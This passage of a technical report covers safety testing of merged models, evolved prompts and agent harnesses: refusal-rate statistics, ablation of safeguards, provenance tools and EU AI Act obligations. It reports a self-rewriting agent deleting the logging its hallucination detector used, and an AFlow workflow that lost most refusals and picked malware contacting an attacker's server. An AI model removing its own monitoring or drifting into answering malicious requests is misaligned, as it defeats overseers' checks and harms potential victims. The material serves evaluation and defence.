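One-layer ablations kept all six AppWorld harnesses protected and led to much less misuse with Qwen3-30B than the large audit did (4% against 21%), using similar computation. They don't guarantee a margin of 2, because 30 runs are too few to measure harm rates near 5% reliably. Four of the six harnesses ended with a margin of 1. In the three-step version of OpsSim, the gate kept three safeguards in every loop, but success was 35 points lower than with the greedy gate. The gate tests only whether safeguards are present, not whether their wording is as strong as before,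 and it let VERIFY become weaker in all three loops with free rewriting.

Checking edits separately can also miss harm that appears immediately, without a change of model. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) reports 43 pairs of harness updates that were safe individually but unsafe together, and 18 groups of three that failed only when all three updates were combined. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since 20 updates form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The paper proposes monitoring the running agent and, after each change, checking only the parts of the harness that interact with that change.

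### Planted deletions and failed predictions

The experiments show how gates respond to pressure on safeguards, but they don't measure how often optimizers erode safeguards in practice. Each environment has one kind of harm and four written safeguards, and most comparisons involve six loops per gate. Real optimizers do sometimes remove safeguards. For example, So and colleagues cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code, which removed the logging that its hallucination detector relied on.

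Many written safeguards may also be unnecessary for strong models. In a customer-service benchmark, So and colleagues deleted the rule that the agent must ask for confirmation before changing a customer's data. DeepSeek still asked before all 136 changes. Deleting such a rule has no effect until someone switches to a model that doesn't ask by default.

So and colleagues recorded 177 predictions, most of them before seeing any related results. Of these, 113 held, 49 failed, 9 held in part and 6 could not be scored. Predictions held in seven of the 14 tests behind the main claims. In the other seven, the effect was smaller than predicted in three and larger in two, and a harm-aware gate was weaker than predicted in two. They say that none of these misses reverses a claim. But they developed the drift explanation only after a predicted selection effect in AppWorld failed to replicate, so the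 AppWorld loops are a weaker test of that explanation than they appear from the numbers alone. The batch-size result is stronger evidence, because they predicted in advance where protection would fail, and all seven predictions about batch size and the share of trap tasks held.

### AFlow and the loss of refusals

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, report a much larger loss of safety with the model unchanged. They used AFlow, which optimizes a workflow, the program that arranges several calls to a model. AFlow uses Monte Carlo tree search, which keeps a tree of earlier workflows and uses their scores to decide which branch to extend next, whereas GEPA evolves a population. The risk is similar because the score again measures only task performance.

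The search began with a single call to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and ran for 20 rounds on ordinary programming problems. Shao and colleagues then tested the first and best workflows on RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious software. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

The winning workflow, which looked harmless, asked the model for three separate solutions and then had it choose among them. Shao and colleagues found that, when choosing, the model could favour a more detailed answer even when that answer was more dangerous. In one case, it chose code that communicated with an attacker's server over code that only pretended to by printing a message.

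A rough calculation shows that this step alone could remove most refusals without any change in the model's willingness to refuse. If each attempt refused 36.3% of the time independently, and the last step chose a refusal only when all three attempts refused, the workflow would refuse 0.363³, or 4.8%, of requests, close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured. Real attempts at the same request are not independent, so the match may be partly luck.

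Shao and colleagues added an instruction to consider safety when combining the answers. This raised the refusal rate only to 13.1% and lowered the attack success rate to 77.5%.

Adding text to the prompt can also weaken refusals. An agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B refused 99.4% of the RedCode-Gen requests at first. It then went through three rounds of solving ordinary software problems and saving the strategies it learned. With those notes in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of the requests. Telling the agent to treat the notes as reference material and make its own decision raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

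## Testing an evolved model or prompt before deployment

No standard procedure appears to exist for testing evolved models or prompts. The sequence below combines checks that developers already use with others that follow from the experiments on merging, evolution strategies (ES) and prompt evolution.

| Step | Reason | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rescore the winner on unseen tasks | A search picks lucky scores as well as good variants | Established |
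| 2. Test the child, not only its parents | A merge can be less safe than any of its parents | Established in merging research |
| 3. Compare refusals, over-refusals and harmful responses with every parent's | A task score leaves all three free to change | Established for plain requests, inferred for other languages and long conversations |
| 4. Repeat dangerous-capability tests when a merge combines skills | A child can outscore its parents | Established for the most capable models, inferred for merges |
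| 5. Remove safeguards one at a time, and retest after a change of model | Working safeguards hide the loss of others | Inferred from a few small experiments |
| 6. Record parents, recipe, fitness and seeds | Nobody can check or repeat the search otherwise | Established in principle, often skipped |

### Rescoring the winner on unseen tasks

A search compares many noisy scores and keeps the highest, so the winner's score usually overstates how good it is. Suppose a search scores 100 variants on 200 questions each, and every variant has a true accuracy of 70%. The standard error of one score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score will be about 8 points too high. On 200 new questions, the winner should score about 70%.

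Real variants answer the same questions, so the errors in their scores are not fully independent. An unusually easy set of questions raises every score, but this shared error doesn't affect which variant wins. If shared error makes up half of the error variance, the selection bias in the example falls from 8 points to 5.7.

Some variants usually are better than others, and then part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, estimate how much a search on fresh questions overstates the winner's gain as

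(1 − h²) · κ · √(s² + e²), with h² = s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the variants' true accuracy, e is the standard deviation of the error they don't share, and κ is the expected maximum of a set of standard normal draws, one per variant. κ is 1.03 for four variants, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. If s and e are both 3.2 points, the best of 100 variants looks 11.5 points better than the average one, and half of that lead reflects higher true accuracy.

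Selection scores overstate accuracy more when a search reuses a small set of questions for many rounds. Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for 20 rounds, with four rewrites per round, and checked the results on 600 questions that the search never used. When the search used 16 questions for selection, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the unseen questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

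GEPA's validation scores had the same bias. The table shows the gains, in percentage points, when Hu and Tang started GEPA from its own best prompt on two tasks, sorting questions by type (TREC) and sorting bank customers' queries (Banking77).

| Task | Validation questions | Gain on validation questions | Gain on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| TREC | 256 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
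| Banking77 | 16 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| Banking77 | 256 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

These figures don't cast doubt on the gains that Agrawal and colleagues published for GEPA, because they used separate test sets.

Hu and Tang tried stricter acceptance rules: significance tests, a threshold calibrated on pilot runs, and confirming each winner on the other half of the questions. None reliably beat simply keeping the better score over whole runs, and the significance tests lost most of the available gain on TREC. Scoring the first and last prompts on 64 unused questions worked better as a check. It removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, using a tenth of the search's evaluation budget. That error is still as large as many gains, so confirming an improvement of a few points takes several hundred questions.

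The unseen tasks should include some unrelated to the fitness score, since models trained with ES kept losing other abilities after they had learned the target task.

Selection also inflates safety scores. If fitness includes the refusal rate, the winner is chosen partly because it happened to do well on that particular list of harmful requests. The final test therefore needs different requests and preferably a different judge. The final test can also become part of the search by accident, for instance when a developer tests five finalists and releases the one with the highest safety score. If all five really refuse 95% of harmful requests and the test has 590 of them, the chosen model's score will overstate its refusal rate by about one percentage point on average.

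### Testing the child against every parent

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* that merging models which each pass safety tests can produce an unsafe one. Testing the original models therefore can't replace testing the merged model.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) counters that merging a chat model with the raw model it came from adds no new risk. The raw model is already public, so the paper argues that the merge is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone." This is reasonable for people who set out to misuse a model, because they could download the raw one. But a company's customers will use the merge in place of the chat model, not the raw model. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, the merges' safety scores fell as the share of the raw model rose, and levelled off near the raw models' own scores of roughly 43%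 to 60%. Hammoud and colleagues also found merges that were less safe than either parent, so the weaker parent's safety is not a guaranteed minimum for merges in general.

The test should use the version that users will get, including its system prompt, any weight compression and the surrounding program. AFlow's winning workflow lost most of the model's refusals, even though the model itself had not changed.

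Comparing the child with every parent helps explain a loss of safety. If the child refuses less often than its safest parent but as often as a weaker one, it probably inherited the weaker behaviour, and reducing that parent's share of the merge may help. If it refuses less often than all of them, the merge itself has damaged refusal, and the likely cause is the method or its settings. For an ES model, the comparison is with the model before training, and for an evolved prompt, it is with the same model under the old prompt.

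The comparison should cover refusals, over-refusals and harmful responses together, because a collapsed merge can look very safe on one measure.

### How many harmful requests a test needs

Small tests miss small losses. To compare a parent that refuses a share p₁ of harmful requests with a child that refuses p₂, the number of requests needed per model is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

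The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5%, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the fall. For a fall from 98% to 95%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0671 / 0.0009, or about 585. The table uses a slightly more exact version, which gives 590.

| Parent refuses, % | Child refuses, % | Requests needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 90 | 140 |
| 98 | 95 | 590 |
| 98 | 97 | 3,830 |
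| 75 | 70 | 1,250 |

When a model's refusal rate on harmful requests falls from 98% to 95%, it fails to refuse two and a half times as often. A test with 200 requests per model would detect this drop only about 37% of the time. HEx-PHI, which several of the merging studies used, has 330 requests, so it is too small for this comparison on its own.

A developer needs fewer requests if both models get the same ones and the test counts only those that one model answers and the other refuses. Suppose the child answers 3.5% of all requests where the parent refused, and refuses 0.5% where the parent answered. The refusal rate falls by three percentage points, and a paired test needs only about 350 requests to detect the change.

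Judge errors have the opposite effect. Suppose the true harmful-response rates are 2% for the parent and 5% for the child, and the judge catches 80% of harmful replies but also flags 3% of safe ones. The measured rates are then 4.5% and 6.9%. Because the gap is smaller and the noise is greater, an unpaired test needs about 1,600 requests per model. *SafeMERGE* (2025) takes the sensible precaution of using a second classifier, ShieldGemma, to check Llama Guard 3's scores for replies to harmful requests from two datasets.

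A test of 20 requests would nearly always find no statistically significant difference between parent and child, so such a result is not evidence that the child is safe. It is better to set the largest acceptable fall in refusal rate before testing and release the child only if the confidence interval excludes a larger fall. If both models have a true refusal rate of 98%, testing each on about 340 requests gives an 80% chance of ruling out a fall of three percentage points.

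A model that gives no harmful responses in testing may still give some after deployment. If it gives none in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its true rate of harmful responses is about 3/n, or 1.5% for 200 trials. At that rate, a service that received 100,000 harmful requests could answer 1,500 of them.

### Languages, long conversations and benchmark faults

Most of the merging studies tested plain English requests, which may not resemble how people will use the merged model. Merges often combine parents trained in different languages, as Sakana AI's search did. If the merged model's refusals came mainly from the English-speaking parent, it might refuse a request in English but answer it in Japanese. This is a guess about evolved models, since none of the merging experiments above compared refusals across languages. A developer can check it by having fluent speakers translate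 the same requests and testing the model on them.

Testing three measures in five languages takes 15 comparisons. If the comparisons are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed is about 54%. Dividing the significance level by 15 removes most of these alarms but raises the number of requests needed per comparison from 590 to about 1,070.

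In long conversations, a small difference in refusal rate can become a large difference in how often a model complies at least once. Suppose a user repeats a harmful request in different words for ten turns, and the model's answers are independent. A model that refuses 98% of the time would refuse all ten requests in 82% of conversations, and one that refuses 95% of the time would do so in 60%. Real answers are not independent, because a refusal may make the model more likely to refuse again, or repeated requests may gradually make it more likely to comply. The test therefore needs whole conversations, each counted as one trial.

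Public safety benchmarks also have faults that matter more after a search:

- Developers can train on public requests, so a parent may have learned to refuse those particular sentences.
- Judges can distort the results, as they did with copyright requests in the tests by Ma and colleagues.
- Plain requests miss weaknesses that attacks reveal, as they did with the merge of Gemma-2-9B.
- One reply per request can miss rare failures. If a model answers a request harmfully 10% of the time, ten samples catch it 65% of the time.

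Writing new requests for the test avoids the first fault. People should also read a sample of the replies to check whether the judge assessed them correctly. The harmless requests that test for over-refusal need the same sample sizes.

### Dangerous capabilities after a merge

Refusal tests measure whether a model declines harmful requests, while dangerous-capability tests measure whether it could help with them, for example by asking about the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. In the European Union, providers of the most capable models must already evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, and document the evaluations, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models.

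The need to repeat these tests after a merge is inferred from results on ordinary skills. Sakana AI's merged model did far better at Japanese mathematics than any of its parents, because the task needed two skills and no parent had both. Merging a biology specialist with a model that plans long tasks might produce a similar improvement on a dangerous task, even if each parent had passed its own test.

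There is little direct evidence that this happens. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* includes results on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, for chat models merged with their base versions. Scores stayed almost flat as the mixing share went from 0.1 to 0.9, and Qwen-2.5-7B always scored between 60% and 62%. But both parents had the same pre-training, so neither had much hazardous knowledge that the other lacked, and the result is weak evidence about merging two specialists. WMDP also measures knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a project, where a combination of skills would matter most.

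Testing a merged model for dangerous capabilities is worthwhile when its parent models contribute different skills needed for the same dangerous task, or when the merge adds reasoning ability to a model with specialist knowledge. A merge for school mathematics hardly needs such a test. A capability test that uses an ordinary prompt can underestimate what the same model can do with an evolved one.

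### Removing safeguards one at a time

A deployed model usually has several safeguards, such as its refusal training, a system prompt and a filter that blocks harmful replies. Testing them only together can hide a serious weakening of one. Suppose the model gives harmful responses to 2% of harmful requests before a search and 20% after it, and a filter independently blocks 90% of those responses. With the filter on, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful response rises from 0.2% to 2%, and a test needs about 530 requests per model to detect the change. With the filter off, about 50 requests per model are enough.

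The one-layer ablations described for evolved prompts apply the same idea to written rules. They resemble mutation testing, in which software engineers deliberately add faults to a program to check whether its tests detect them. For AI safeguards, though, the evidence comes mainly from two simulated environments. *Masked Erosion* also explains why a larger test of the complete system is a poor substitute for ablation. If a deletion causes new harm in 0.8% of runs, an 80% chance of detecting it requires about 200 paired runs. Distinguishing a harm rate of 0.8% from one of 2.5% requires about 700 runs of each version.

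A developer who can do more runs can average the harm rate over all single removals. In a comparison by So and colleagues, this average predicted how often a weaker model would misuse credentials better than the margin did, with both measured on the search's own model. The rank correlation with misuse was 0.80 for the average and 0.65 for the margin, but the average takes far more runs to measure.

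The developer should repeat the removals whenever the model changes, including when the provider updates it or when some requests are switched to a cheaper model. Repeating them matters less for harms that a strong model avoids on its own, as So and colleagues found in a benchmark of attacks on agents and in a privacy simulation.

### Recording how the search ran

A useful record lists the exact version of every parent, the merging recipe, the fitness function and its data, the number of variants tried, the random seeds and the safety results. The number of variants is easy to overlook, but readers need it to estimate the selection bias. The seeds help them repeat the search.

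If the record is missing, the weights themselves reveal part of it. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, describe a tool that reads 100 to 300 MB of a seven-billion-parameter model, instead of the full 15 GB, and compares these samples with the same positions in possible parents. Since most merges are weighted sums, the samples y of the merged model should be close to a weighted sum of the parents' samples. The parents are nearly identical in raw weights, which makes a direct fit unreliable, so the tool first subtracts the samples x₀ of the base model:

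y − x₀ ≈ β₁·(x₁ − x₀) + β₂·(x₂ − x₀) + …

The terms in brackets are sampled task vectors, which usually point in quite different directions, so ordinary least squares can estimate the shares β. For Monarch-7B, a DARE-TIES merge with published weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still labelled the evidence for a merge ambiguous, partly because two of the parent models were very similar.

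The method needs a list of candidate parents, and an incomplete list gives misleading shares. It can't handle merges that change the number of layers, such as Sakana AI's data-flow models. It also can't show which score a search optimized or how many variants the search tried, so it is useful for checking a developer's record but can't replace it.

### What model pages on Hugging Face disclose

Developers share most merged models on Hugging Face, which hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. Its field for naming a base model is optional, and nobody verifies the entries. Bin Adil and Aamir cite an earlier measurement by Horwitz and colleagues that more than 60% of models on the site document no parentage. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) finds that filling in missing metadata reveals 86 patterns of reuse missing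 from the incomplete records, so those records give a distorted picture of how models descend from one another.

Safety information is even scarcer, at least outside the most popular models. About 67% of models have a model card, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined about 97,900 models and found an entry for safety risks in 9.8%, training settings in 25.4% and datasets in 39.4%. An older analysis of 159,000 models by Pepe and colleagues, cited in *When Models Meet Users* (2026), found that 14% disclosed their training data and 18% gave information about bias.

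Even for popular models, model cards often lack safety results that a developer could compare a merged model with. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 75.2% of the models had safety-specific fields. But the safety sections often contained only general warnings, such as that the model may produce harmful content, without a test method, observed failures or the conditions under which safety breaks down.

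Within the top 500 models, Chae and colleagues found no meaningful relation between downloads and the depth of this documentation. The company that made the model mattered more than its popularity. This does not contradict a study cited in *Learning From the Best* (2026), which compared a wider range of models and found that the 1,000 most-downloaded had better cards than the bottom 1,000.

These surveys cover models of every kind, so the shares for merges could be higher or lower. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) notes that the cards of derivative models, including merges, often extend the base model's card. Some cards also don't clearly name the base model. Readers may then mistake the base model's safety results for results from the merge, which may never have been tested.

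Chae and colleagues propose a standard "safety card" that would disclose the upstream models, how developers aligned the model and how it behaved in safety tests. An evolved model would also need entries for the fitness function and the number of variants. A developer could add these in a few minutes, since the search software already has this information.

### Who is responsible in EU law

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and anyone who merges or evolves such a model may become a provider themselves. The main guidance is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025. Under these guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk.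 CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's summary, calls this the core test and describes the Commission's compute threshold, one-third of the computation used to train the original model, as a rule of thumb for applying it.

Merging models and evolving prompts both stay far below that threshold because neither involves further training. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computation the original model's training took, the threshold is instead a third of 10²³ operations for ordinary models and a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. A seven-billion-parameter model needs about 14 billion operations for each word fragment. At an assumed 300 fragments per answer, the million or so answers in Sakana AI's search took about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations. Even if a regulator counted all of this as training, the lower threshold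 would be nearly 8,000 times higher.

The compute threshold therefore has little to do with the risk from a merge. A few minutes of averaging can remove most of a model's refusals, while a long training run on harmless data might change them very little. The Commission allows case-by-case assessment, so a merge that greatly changed a model's capabilities could in principle count as significant. But its FAQ states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed one-third of the original computation, so a developer who merges models has little reason to expect a provider's duties.

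Even a modifier who crossed the threshold would have to document only the modification and any new training data. The Act requires safety evaluation from providers of models with systemic risk, and it presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run as part of the same model's life, because techniques such as merging weights make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. The provider must keep the documentation up to date throughout and, if the model has systemic risk, continue to assess and reduce that risk. This rule would cover Cohere's merges of its own experts, but an outsider who made the same merge would probably not take on any duties.

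One alternative is to measure how much the model's behaviour has changed. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) explore this in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Their framework can compare the capabilities or individual answers of the original and modified models directly, or use proxies such as computation and data. Direct comparison suits merges better, because a merge can change many answers with almost no computation. If the comparison included harmful requests, it would use much the same data as a test comparing the merged model's refusals with those of its parents.

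The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them. According to its FAQ, it enforces model providers' duties, including through fines, from 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. No revised version appears to have replaced the 2025 text.

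Licences rarely fill the gap. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models carried permissive open-source licences, which allow few conditions on how others use or change a model. They also point out that California's law on frontier models, like the EU's rules on systemic risk, applies mainly to models above a threshold of training computation, which California sets at 10²⁶ operations.

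The Act also regulates AI systems, the products built on a model, and these rules don't depend on how much computation was used to train the model. CERRE's policy report *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that changing a system or using it for a new purpose can trigger new requirements, for example when a company repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk area. A hospital supplier that put a merged medical model into a high-risk product could therefore have duties for the product even if no one had duties for the merge itself.
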